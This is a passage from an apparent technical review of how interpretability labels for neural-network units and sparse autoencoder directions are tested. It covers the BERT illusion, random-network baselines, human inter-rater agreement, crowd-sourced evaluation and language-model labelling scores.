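Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested human labelers more directly. They first looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a dataset of Quora questions, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they were descriptions of characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron, but that label would have failed on the other two.

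To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. It then prepared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, those that most activated a random direction in the same layer, and sentences drawn at random from a dataset. Two annotators examined each set and recorded any pattern they found. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

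| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A likelihood ratio shows how much a pattern tells us about where a set came from. It divides the probability of finding a pattern in one kind of set by the probability of finding one in another:

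likelihood ratio (neuron against random direction) = 0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 0.98.

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a pile contains equal numbers of sets from neurons and from random directions, so the odds that a set came from a neuron are 1 to 1. If both annotators find a pattern in a set, the odds become 0.98 to 1, a probability of 49%, so the pattern is almost no evidence about where the set came from. If the pile instead mixes sets from neurons with sets of random sentences, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.14, or about 5.7, and the probability rises from 50% to 85%.

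The patterns were mostly real, because random sentences rarely produced them. But they weren't evidence of anything particular about the neuron, because random directions in the same layer produced them just as often. With only 25 and 33 sets, the true rates could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in either direction, so neurons may have a modest advantage, though a large one is unlikely. The result may also vary between networks, since neurons had an advantage over random directions in GoogLeNet.

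The table counts a set as having a pattern if both annotators found at least one, even if they found different ones. The last row's 14% therefore leaves out random sets in which only one annotator found a pattern. In individual judgments of random sets, annotators found a pattern 19 times out of 58, or about a third of the time. Someone who labels units alone should expect a false-alarm rate closer to a third than to 14%.

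### Why the patterns changed

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues gave is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. Sentences from the four datasets occupied different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore differ between datasets.

Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. A list of the northernmost towns in Spain would show a pattern of harbors and fishing boats because those towns are close together on the coast, but "north" does not mean "near the sea". In the same way, the ten sentences farthest along a direction may come from one small neighborhood and share its topic, whatever the direction itself represents. A few unusual Quora questions appeared repeatedly. One, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was among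 the ten sentences with the highest activation for 56 of the layer's 768 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the team left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

The last explanation is that annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets (1.6 per set), while another found 23 in 40 sets (about 0.6 per set). The annotators did not all examine the same sets, but a nearly threefold difference is probably due more to the annotators than to the sentences.

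The neurons did carry some information that held in every dataset. For each neuron and each common word, the team sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. By chance, five numbers rise or fall steadily in 2 of 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time. In a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs did so. In all four datasets, 1.9% did, whereas chance would produce about one in 13 million if the datasets were independent. Many of the words were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which a person reading ten sentences about songs would hardly notice.

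The study's practical advice is to test labels on several datasets. This should distinguish a label for something the neuron responds to everywhere from one that names only the common topic of one neighborhood, which will usually fail on text from elsewhere.

### Autoencoders for language models that had learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to provide better units than neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They used ordinary trained models, models from before any training, and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. One randomized version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or word fragments) as they enter the network.

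They also wanted a comparison with really nothing to label, so they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token. The same word therefore had a different representation every time it occurred.

For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 directions, and the team scored how well each label predicted which tokens activate its direction. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while scores for the version with random input were near chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider in small models, and a 2023 study of single-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

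The labels for the random networks were not necessarily wrong. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations whenever it occurs, so an SAE can find a direction that is active mainly on the word "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will score well. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how a direction's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy. If *p* is each token's share of the total activation, the entropy in bits is

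−Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A direction active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one active equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. A high labeling score cannot show that a network has learned anything, but a researcher can often tell a trained network from a random one by checking what kind of label received the score.

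### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each direction is active, and its decoder contains the directions and uses them to rebuild the original activations. The team trained some SAEs with a fixed random encoder and others with a fixed random decoder. In a milder, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

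The table compares fully trained SAEs with whichever of these versions did best on each measure.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best version with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from written labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Identifying a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

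The 0.87 is less damning than it looks because it comes from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are only partly random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts real feature meets this condition and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore be much closer to a real feature than a random direction typically is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a label may fit without an exact match.

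The soft-frozen SAE was also free to learn its encoder. The encoder determines when a direction is active, which is what a label describes, so the version with a random encoder is the fairer comparison for labels. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its directions scoring above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). Labels for fully trained SAEs contain more than a random encoder can provide. But 30% is still high enough that a few impressive labels are weak evidence, particularly if someone picked them from tens of thousands.

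The team also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many features each one recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

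They also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP. In two of the four layers, the trained directions sometimes had clearer themes than the random ones, but in the other two, many trained directions were ambiguous. This was an informal comparison by eye, so it can't show how often blind labelers would have noticed a difference.

### People and an untrained image network

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested people, although they were mainly interested in how brains learn to see. They compared image networks with the same design but different training. On each trial, a participant saw a target group of 24 images that produced either the strongest or the weakest activations in a channel, then chose which of two other groups matched it. One came from the same end of the channel's range and the other from the opposite end, so guessing would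 be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35 | 68% |
| Only the last layer trained, without category labels | 33 | 60% |
| All layers trained on 10,000 images, without category labels | 35 | 87% |
| Trained on about a million images with category labels | 38 | 96% |

People scored 96% with the fully trained network and 68% with the untrained one, which is already more than a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Training closed about 88% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one, or (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68). The difference between trained and untrained channels was therefore large when people judged them, unlike the difference in automatic scores for Pythia's largest model. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so this doesn't show that people are better judges than automatic methods.

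Every layer of these untrained networks contained fixed filters that the researchers had designed by hand to respond to edges at eight orientations. Some of the 68% may come from those filters, and a network with entirely random weights might score lower. The researchers also used only the 50 channels whose activations varied most, which may be easier to recognize than the rest.

Comparing against an untrained network tests something different from what Colin's team tested with its uninformative reference images, because an untrained network provides real information about units that have learned nothing.

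### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test based on these comparisons. The researcher chooses a score *T*, such as the share of labels that make correct predictions on held-out examples, and calculates it for the real network. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on *B* null networks, which lack the thing under study. The p-value is

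*p* = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a team's labels pass the held-out test for 60 of 100 units in a trained network. The team then labels 100 units in each of 20 untrained networks. One of these networks scores 61 and the others score below 60, so *p* is (1 + 1) / 21, or about 0.095. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the team cannot rule out that an untrained network would do as well. If none of the 20 had reached 60, *p* would have been 1 / 21, or about 0.048.

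The formula adds 1 because the real network is ranked along with the null networks. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to hold any of the 21 ranks, so it would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 / (*B* + 1), however good the labels are, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 null networks.

Even a small difference can produce a small p-value. If the 20 untrained networks all score between 55 and 58, the result is significant, but training accounts for only a few of the 60 successful labels. A result for the whole network also doesn't show which labels are right. A team could calculate a p-value for each unit, but with 1,000 units and a Bonferroni correction, each would need a p-value of at most 0.00005, which would take at least 19,999 null scores per unit.

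The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the tokens and remains after random layers process them, so this result doesn't show that the other layers lack it.

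### Which comparison suits which claim

A random network is the right comparison for only some claims. The researcher has to decide what a feature's label is supposed to show, then choose a comparison that lacks that property but is otherwise as similar as possible.

| Claim | Suitable comparison | What the comparison still contains |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's top images have something in common | Random sets of images from the same dataset | The dataset's usual subjects |
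| The unit is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction | Random directions in the same layer | Everything the network has learned |
| Training produced the feature | The same network design with random weights | Patterns in the images, and effects of the design |
| One particular layer computes the feature | The trained network with random weights in that layer | Whatever earlier layers pass on |
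| The feature depends on the training categories | A network trained with shuffled category labels | Patterns in the training images |

The random sets in the top row are the only strict decoys, meaning that any confident label for them is probably a mistake, though a small set may share a theme by chance. With random directions and untrained networks, a labeler can describe the images correctly even though the label does not support the researcher's claim. A team that mixes these kinds of decoy should report the results for each separately, because a combined figure would mix errors of perception with errors of inference.

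Decoys also have to look like the real items. A labeler who sees one page of static among 50 pages of photographs will know it is the decoy. Top-activating photographs from an untrained network are harder to spot than synthetic images from the same network, which may look much noisier than those from a trained one. Similarly, Heap and colleagues matched the size of their random weights to that of the trained weights, and on some measures the resulting networks resembled the trained models more closely than the same models did before training.

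Some researchers, including Heap and colleagues in discussing their own results, point out that a random network may preserve or even strengthen the structure of its input, in which case an SAE may be describing the network faithfully. A good score on a random network therefore does not prove that the method invents features. But a good score alone does not show what a network has learned either, and a researcher who claims that it does needs to show what the trained network adds beyond the random one.

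The difference SAEs find between trained and random networks depends on the subject. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so a method that picks out rare inputs will seem to find concepts. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any one symbol. If they are right, untrained networks are an especially important comparison for features that are easy to see in the input, such as single words, colors and simple textures.

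Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list as an open problem how to tell whether an apparent structure comes from the input data, the network's processing or the minds of the researchers. The comparisons in the table can help to separate these sources, but no single one separates all three. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature by strength, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes, and say that each claim needs a reference for the property it asserts.

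A label can beat every comparison in the table and still name the wrong cause, as "dog's head" would have for unit 143, so it also needs to be tested on inputs that separate the possible causes.

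## Blind labeling and agreement between human labelers, 2009 to 2026

Comparing real units with decoys requires someone to judge both. Human judgments are more convincing if the judges don't know which items are real and if several of them independently reach the same answer. Researchers who study SAEs have often hidden an item's source from the judges, but they have measured agreement less often. Two studies from 2026 measured it, and their figures range from almost no agreement to very good agreement.

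### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. A topic might give high probability to "film", "theater" and "director". As with units, people look at the top items and decide what the topic is about. Researchers used to support their models by printing a few topics that looked meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead gave people a puzzle with a right answer.

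For each topic, the team took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic. The intruder also had to be probable in another topic, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw the six words in random order and chose the one that didn't belong. Most people quickly pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

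Eight workers judged each topic, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder. A worker who guessed would be right one time in six. If all eight guessed independently, at least four would be right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 0.5 is good evidence that the other five words have something in common.

The team compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that was usually best at predicting unseen text produced the topics that people found least coherent. Researchers who chose models by how well they predicted text might therefore have been choosing topics that were harder to interpret.

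One low-scoring topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers agreed that "taxis" was the intruder, but they were wrong, because the model had put it in the topic. Someone asked to name the topic would probably have written "politics" and ignored "taxis". This also shows that people who can't find the answer don't guess independently, so the 3% figure is somewhat optimistic.

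In a second task, workers read the title and opening of a document and saw four topics, three of which the model had assigned to it, and had to choose the fourth. A correct answer scored 0. A wrong answer scored the natural log of the fourth topic's share of the document, according to the model, divided by the chosen topic's share. If those shares were 1% and 20%, the worker scored ln(0.01 / 0.20), or about −3. Workers did well on the encyclopedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on the one about books, which touches on history, science and commerce.

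After answering, workers could see the "correct" answer, which the team presented as another user's response. Chang and colleagues found no sign of bias from this in small experiments, but a study of units should probably not copy it, because feedback could teach labelers what the researchers expect.

Researchers could adapt the puzzle to feature images by mixing five top-activating images of one unit with an image that strongly activates only another unit. Finding the intruder shows that the other five images share a visible theme, but not what the unit responds to. The intruder therefore needs to separate the likely labels. For unit 143, a hairless dog would do this better than a truck. The puzzle also needs decoys, because images that strongly activate a random direction may share a theme too, as sentences did in BERT.

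### What raters of SAE directions could see

Most studies that rate SAE directions still measure whether they look interpretable. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had one author rate SAE directions and neurons from a small language model without knowing which were which. The SAE directions scored much higher. Blinding made it harder for the rater to favor the team's own method, but with only one rater, nobody could calculate agreement.

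*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used human raters to compare a new type of SAE with the standard type. Five people rated 150 directions from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the directions in random order and did not know the type of SAE, the layer, or which part of the layer the activations came from. For each direction, they wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the direction was interpretable.

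Because of a debugging problem, raters judged the SAEs for Gemma's attention layers separately, so they weren't blind to the site. This probably did little harm to the main comparison, because raters still didn't know which type of SAE they were looking at. But it makes comparisons between sites less trustworthy, since raters may have expected attention layers to be harder to interpret.

Apparently, only one person rated each direction. For Pythia, three sites, five layers, two types of SAE and five raters make exactly 150 ratings. Every rater judged both types at every site and layer, so a strict rater lowered the scores of both. On a scale from 0 to 2, the new type scored 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This design is efficient for comparing two methods, but it can't show whether a second person would have accepted any particular explanation. The study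 also had no decoys, so it doesn't show how often the same raters would have answered "yes" for a random direction.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied a similar procedure to image networks. The authors rated a mix of 640 SAE directions and neurons from each layer without knowing which were which. They worried that their familiarity with the field might bias the results, so they also recruited 16 students with no special knowledge of it. Both groups found SAE directions more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

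That is good evidence for the general conclusion, but similar averages, like matching Rorschach totals, don't show that people agreed about individual items.

Besides images, the raters in this study saw the name of the photograph category that activated the direction most. The researchers found the category name helpful, but it could also suggest a label. For example, a rater who sees dog fur beside the name of a breed may write down the breed.

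The team later labeled about 6,600 directions and refined the labels by repeatedly checking each other's work. This probably improved the labels, but once a team has settled its disagreements, readers can't tell how common they were. A team could easily keep each person's first label and calculate agreement from those labels before discussing them.

### Nine raters and a chatbot

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely its human evaluators agreed. The study stored statistics about parts of a network in records called Manifestation Units, which a chatbot used to answer questions such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" People rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. For a network that generates faces, the ratings from nine evaluators had an average intraclass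 correlation (ICC) of 0.066 and an alpha of 0.021. For an image classifier, the figures were 0.060 and −0.009.

Chouman and colleagues argue that the raters nevertheless agreed in practice, because 78.4% of pairs of ratings for the face network were within one point of each other. But two people choosing uniformly at random from five ratings would be within one point 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs). The figure is higher when most ratings are high, and these averaged about 4. If 10% of ratings were twos, 15% threes, 40% fours and 35% fives, the average would also be 4, and two people drawing at random from them would match exactly 31.5% of the time and come within one point 74.5% of the time. The real raters matched exactly 32.1% of the time, so most of their apparent agreement could come from a shared habit of giving fours and fives.

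The team attributes the low ICC to expertise, because experts gave lower ratings than beginners. A consistent difference between groups does lower the version of the ICC they used, but this one is too small to explain the result. For the face network, beginners averaged 4.17, intermediate users 4.11 and experts 3.76, and the variance of those three averages is only about 0.03. Among pairs of ratings of the same answer, 46.3% differed by one point and 21.6% by at least two, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 + 0.216 × 4, or 1.33. The variance among ratings of the same answer is half of that, or at least 0.66. Removing the differences between the three groups would leave the ICC at about 0.07.

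Chouman and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which measures how closely raters agree on the order of the seven qualities, regardless of how generously each rater scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and nine people ranking at random would average 1/9, or about 0.11. W was 0.26 for the face network, which indicates slight agreement, and 0.08 for the classifier, which is no more than chance.

A better explanation may be that the chatbot's answers were all of similar quality. It drew on stored statistics, and in automatic tests it quoted them correctly more than 94% of the time. If few answers are clearly bad, even careful raters will have a low ICC, just as clinicians did for a shading code on which their patients hardly differed. The low figures don't prove that the raters were careless, but they mean that one person's rating was almost no help in telling which answers were better.

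Averaging over more raters helps, but slowly. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.066, nine raters reach about 0.39. It would take 57 to reach 0.80.

### Two researchers and 40 explanations

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement in *From Input to Output*. They built an AI agent that describes which inputs activate an SAE direction, which outputs the direction makes more likely, and how the two are connected. For example, one direction responds to tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu more likely. Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated the plausibility of 40 such explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing the agent's automatic scores or each other's ratings.

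If ratings of 4 and 5 count as a pass, the two labelers agreed on 37 of the 40 explanations, a kappa of 0.83. They also labeled the relation between inputs and outputs as "equivalent" if both expressed the same concept, "shift" if they expressed different but connected concepts, and "break" if they had no clear connection. They agreed on 28 of the 40 labels, a kappa of 0.58.

A kappa of 0.58 with 70% agreement implies that chance agreement was about 29%. If both researchers had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least 33%. They must therefore have used some labels at different rates, which suggests that they drew the boundaries between labels in different places.

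The boundaries between categories are not obvious. Liu and colleagues label a direction equivalent when it responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", but label it a shift when it responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight". Students who scored Rorschach responses had a similar difficulty. They agreed on whether color had played a part but not on how much it had mattered. More worked examples in the labelers' instructions might help.

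### Why the results differ

| | Chatbot answers | Explanations of SAE directions |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Chouman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| Raters | Nine, from beginners to experts | Two SAE researchers |
| Items | Answers with an average rating of about 4 | 40 directions with low, middle and high automatic scores |
| Ratings within one point | 78.4% | 92.5% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | Alpha of 0.02 | Kappa of 0.83 for pass or fail, 0.58 for relation labels |

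The number of points on the scale doesn't explain the gap. Liu's raters also used a five-point scale, and their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.84.

In Chouman's study, usefulness had the highest ICC of the seven qualities for both networks, above correctness. This is some evidence that vague questions didn't cause the disagreement, though people may differ on what makes an answer "useful" or "trustworthy".

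Expertise may matter more. Two specialists probably have a similar idea of what a good explanation looks like, while nine people with mixed backgrounds may not. But specialists can also agree because they share assumptions, like the clinicians who thought atypical eyes in a drawing meant suspiciousness. In Chouman's study, the experts' ratings of the classifier answers varied more than the beginners' did.

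The range of items seems the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues deliberately included directions with both good and poor scores, which gave the raters clear differences to notice. If both raters had passed 90% of the explanations and still agreed on 92.5% of them, kappa would have been only 0.58. But the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A direct test would give the same raters two sets of explanations, one with nearly all good explanations and one with half of them swapped between units.

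Liu's sample was also small. With three disagreements in 40, the long-run rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

Neither study asked people to write labels. Accepting someone else's explanation is easier than writing one, and a vague explanation may satisfy everybody, like the horoscope-style reports that Forer gave his students. High agreement that an explanation is "plausible" therefore doesn't mean that two people would write the same label for the same images. Colin's team did collect people's own descriptions, but used a language model to measure how similar they were.

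### Asking about the image instead of the unit

Earlier crowd studies of unit labels in image networks typically showed workers a label and the unit's top-activating images, and asked how well they matched. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this ignores weaker activations and images that fit the label but don't activate the unit. In such a study, the label "animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that responds only to cats.

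They gave workers a simpler task, which was to look at 15 images and select those that contain a named concept, such as a lizard. The workers didn't have to interpret the unit at all. The team then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the unit's activations:

ρ = average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*c* − mean of *c*) / (*s*ₐ*s*꜀),

where *a* is the unit's activation for an image, *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and *s*ₐ and *s*꜀ are their standard deviations. The correlation is high only if the unit is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent.

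Calculating it exactly would require workers to judge all 50,000 images in the dataset. With three workers per image at $0.004 per judgment, that would cost $600 for one label of one unit.

A small random sample requires less labeling but usually misses rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain lizards, a random sample of 90 will contain no lizards about 91% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven selection. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contained the concept. An image's chance of selection depended mainly on the product of its activation and SigLIP's estimate, after subtracting the average from each.

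Suppose 10 of 1,000 images each contribute 100 to a total and the rest contribute nothing, so the average contribution is 1. A researcher who gives each of those 10 images a 5% chance on every draw will draw one of them half the time. Uniform sampling would give each a 0.1% chance, so the researcher multiplies its contribution by 0.001 / 0.05, which turns 100 into 2. Half the draws give 2 and half give 0, so the average is still 1, but a few dozen draws are enough to estimate it well.

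In the team's tests, this method needed about one thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. It works less well where SigLIP fails to recognize the concept. The correction still applies, but the images SigLIP misses are rarely drawn and carry a large weight when they are, which makes the estimate unstable.

### Combining workers who make mistakes

Workers also make mistakes. To measure how often, Oikarinen and colleagues had nine workers label each of 300 images for five units with clear concepts, and found an error rate of about 13%. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images showed lizards, a worker with this error rate would find about 43 of them and wrongly report lizards in about 6,500 other images.

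Majority voting ignores how rare the concept is, so the team used Bayes' rule instead. If *P* is the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks, and *e* is the error rate, then after *y* workers have answered "yes" and *n* have answered "no", the probability is

*P*(1 − *e*)ʸ*e*ⁿ / [*P*(1 − *e*)ʸ*e*ⁿ + (1 − *P*)*e*ʸ(1 − *e*)ⁿ].

If the probability that "yes" is correct starts at 1% and two workers both answer "yes", it rises to only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate raises the starting probability to 50%, the same two answers bring it to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates this way reduced the number of judgments needed by a further factor of about five.

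The main study tested labels from five automatic methods for 100 units in each of two networks, or 1,000 labels. Two workers judged each of 90 images per label at $0.004 per judgment, which cost $0.72 per label and $720 in total. The team estimates that without the two savings, which cut the cost by factors of 30 and 5, the study would have cost 150 times as much, or $108,000. Labeling every image for every label would have cost $600 per label, or $600,000. From the tests on five units, the team expected its estimated correlations to be off by about 12% on average, or 16% without SigLIP's guesses in the last step.

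The best method's labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the units' activations. Workers' mistakes lower this figure, but it still suggests that a short label usually describes only a small part of what a unit does across a whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues think this method won because it was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. It used SigLIP to choose its labels, so a test that relied on SigLIP might have favored it. It still came first when the team left SigLIP out of the Bayesian step, although SigLIP had helped select the images.

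Kappa is lower for rare concepts, so equally accurate workers can have very different kappas. Two workers who each make independent mistakes on 13% of images have a kappa of 0.55 if the concept is in half the images, but only 0.05 if it is in 1% of them.

Real mistakes are probably not independent. Several workers may mistake the same newt for a lizard, just as seven of eight chose "taxis", and the formula would then overstate how likely their shared answer is to be correct. The team also measured the error rate on unambiguous concepts, and workers would probably make more mistakes with a label such as "fur-like texture". The team warns that crowd studies may favor simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge.

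## Language models as labelers and judges, 2023 to 2026

A single sparse autoencoder can have 65,536 directions, far more than people can label by hand. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write and check labels. A model doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, and it has no access to the researcher's hypothesis unless someone puts it in the prompt. But researchers usually give it the same kind of top-activating examples that mislead people, and a wrong label can get a high score.

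### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the method in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a class:

1. The team runs 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and selects the 20 that activate the neuron most.
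2. GPT-4 reads these passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some test passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.

The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring labels only describe a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

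The team raised the scores by choosing different units. Neurons in one layer averaged 0.147, while directions in the same layer averaged 0.718 after the team adjusted them until GPT-4 could predict them well. These directions may be better units than neurons, but the team chose them because they were easy to label, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-4 understood more of the layer.

### How the scores work

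Later researchers added simpler tests. All of those below use a language model as the judge, though people can take them too.

| Score | What the judge receives | What the judge has to work out | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A label and a passage | The unit's activation on every token | 0 |
| Detection | A label and several passages | Which passages activate the unit | 0.5 |
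| Fuzzing | A label and passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens activate the unit | 0.5 |
| Intruder | Five passages and no label | Which passage doesn't activate the unit | 0.2 |

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompts for one SAE direction. The labeling model received 15 passages that mentioned things such as a round bowl, circular craters on the Moon and a round mosquito bite. Its label was about words that describe round or circular shapes.

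One of the passages describes a tube that may be cylindrical, with a circular cross section. The direction's activation was 16.75 on "cylindrical", 55 on "circular" and zero on "tube" and "may". If a judge predicts 10 for both "cylindrical" and "circular" and 0 for the other two words, the simulation score is 0.80. Predicting 3 instead of 10 for "cylindrical" would raise the score to almost 1, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale.

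For detection, the judge read 15 new passages. Five use "round" or "circular" for a shape or a finish, such as a watch's circular bezel, and another mentions the eleventh round of a racing series. Suppose the direction responds to the word "round" in any sense, so that it is active in all six. A judge who follows the label will choose the five and leave out the race, getting 14 of 15 answers right, so the label scores 93% even though it gives the wrong cause. Testing it properly would take more passages that use "round" in other senses, such as rounds of drinks or applause.

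An intruder test avoids this problem by leaving out the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) bases one on the word puzzles for topic models. Four passages activate the unit to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other units. As with the word puzzles, a good result doesn't support any particular label.

### What automation improves

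Language models make it affordable to test many more labels. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. A simpler method, which compares numerical summaries of the label and the passages, would cost about $50 for 100,000 units.

Blinding a language model is easy, because a researcher can leave the hypothesis and the unit's origin out of the prompt. A model can also start each item with no memory of earlier ones. Paulo and Belrose note that their human testers could remember earlier passages from the same unit, whereas the model was given each puzzle separately. The labeler of unit 379 started seeing afterimages of curves after hundreds of pictures, which would not happen to a model. A model can label thousands of decoys for little extra money.

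A prompt can still suggest an answer. Jin and colleagues told the labeling model in their prompt that each neuron activates on some particular word or concept, much as Gosselin and Schyns told their participants to expect a letter S. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing the answer "no clear pattern" and checking how often the model gives it for decoys.

Language models may now write better labels than people in some cases. Chiaburu and colleagues compared a language model with people on two directions from an SAE for images. The model's labels and predictions scored higher, even though it read captions instead of seeing the images. Two directions are too few for a general conclusion, and a caption may leave out a texture that a person would notice.

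### Repeating the test with other passages

Running the same model on the same prompt again usually gives a similar answer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a unit also keeps its score when details of the procedure change. They scored about 250 SAE directions from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The table shows the intraclass correlations for Pythia, then Apertus.

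| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

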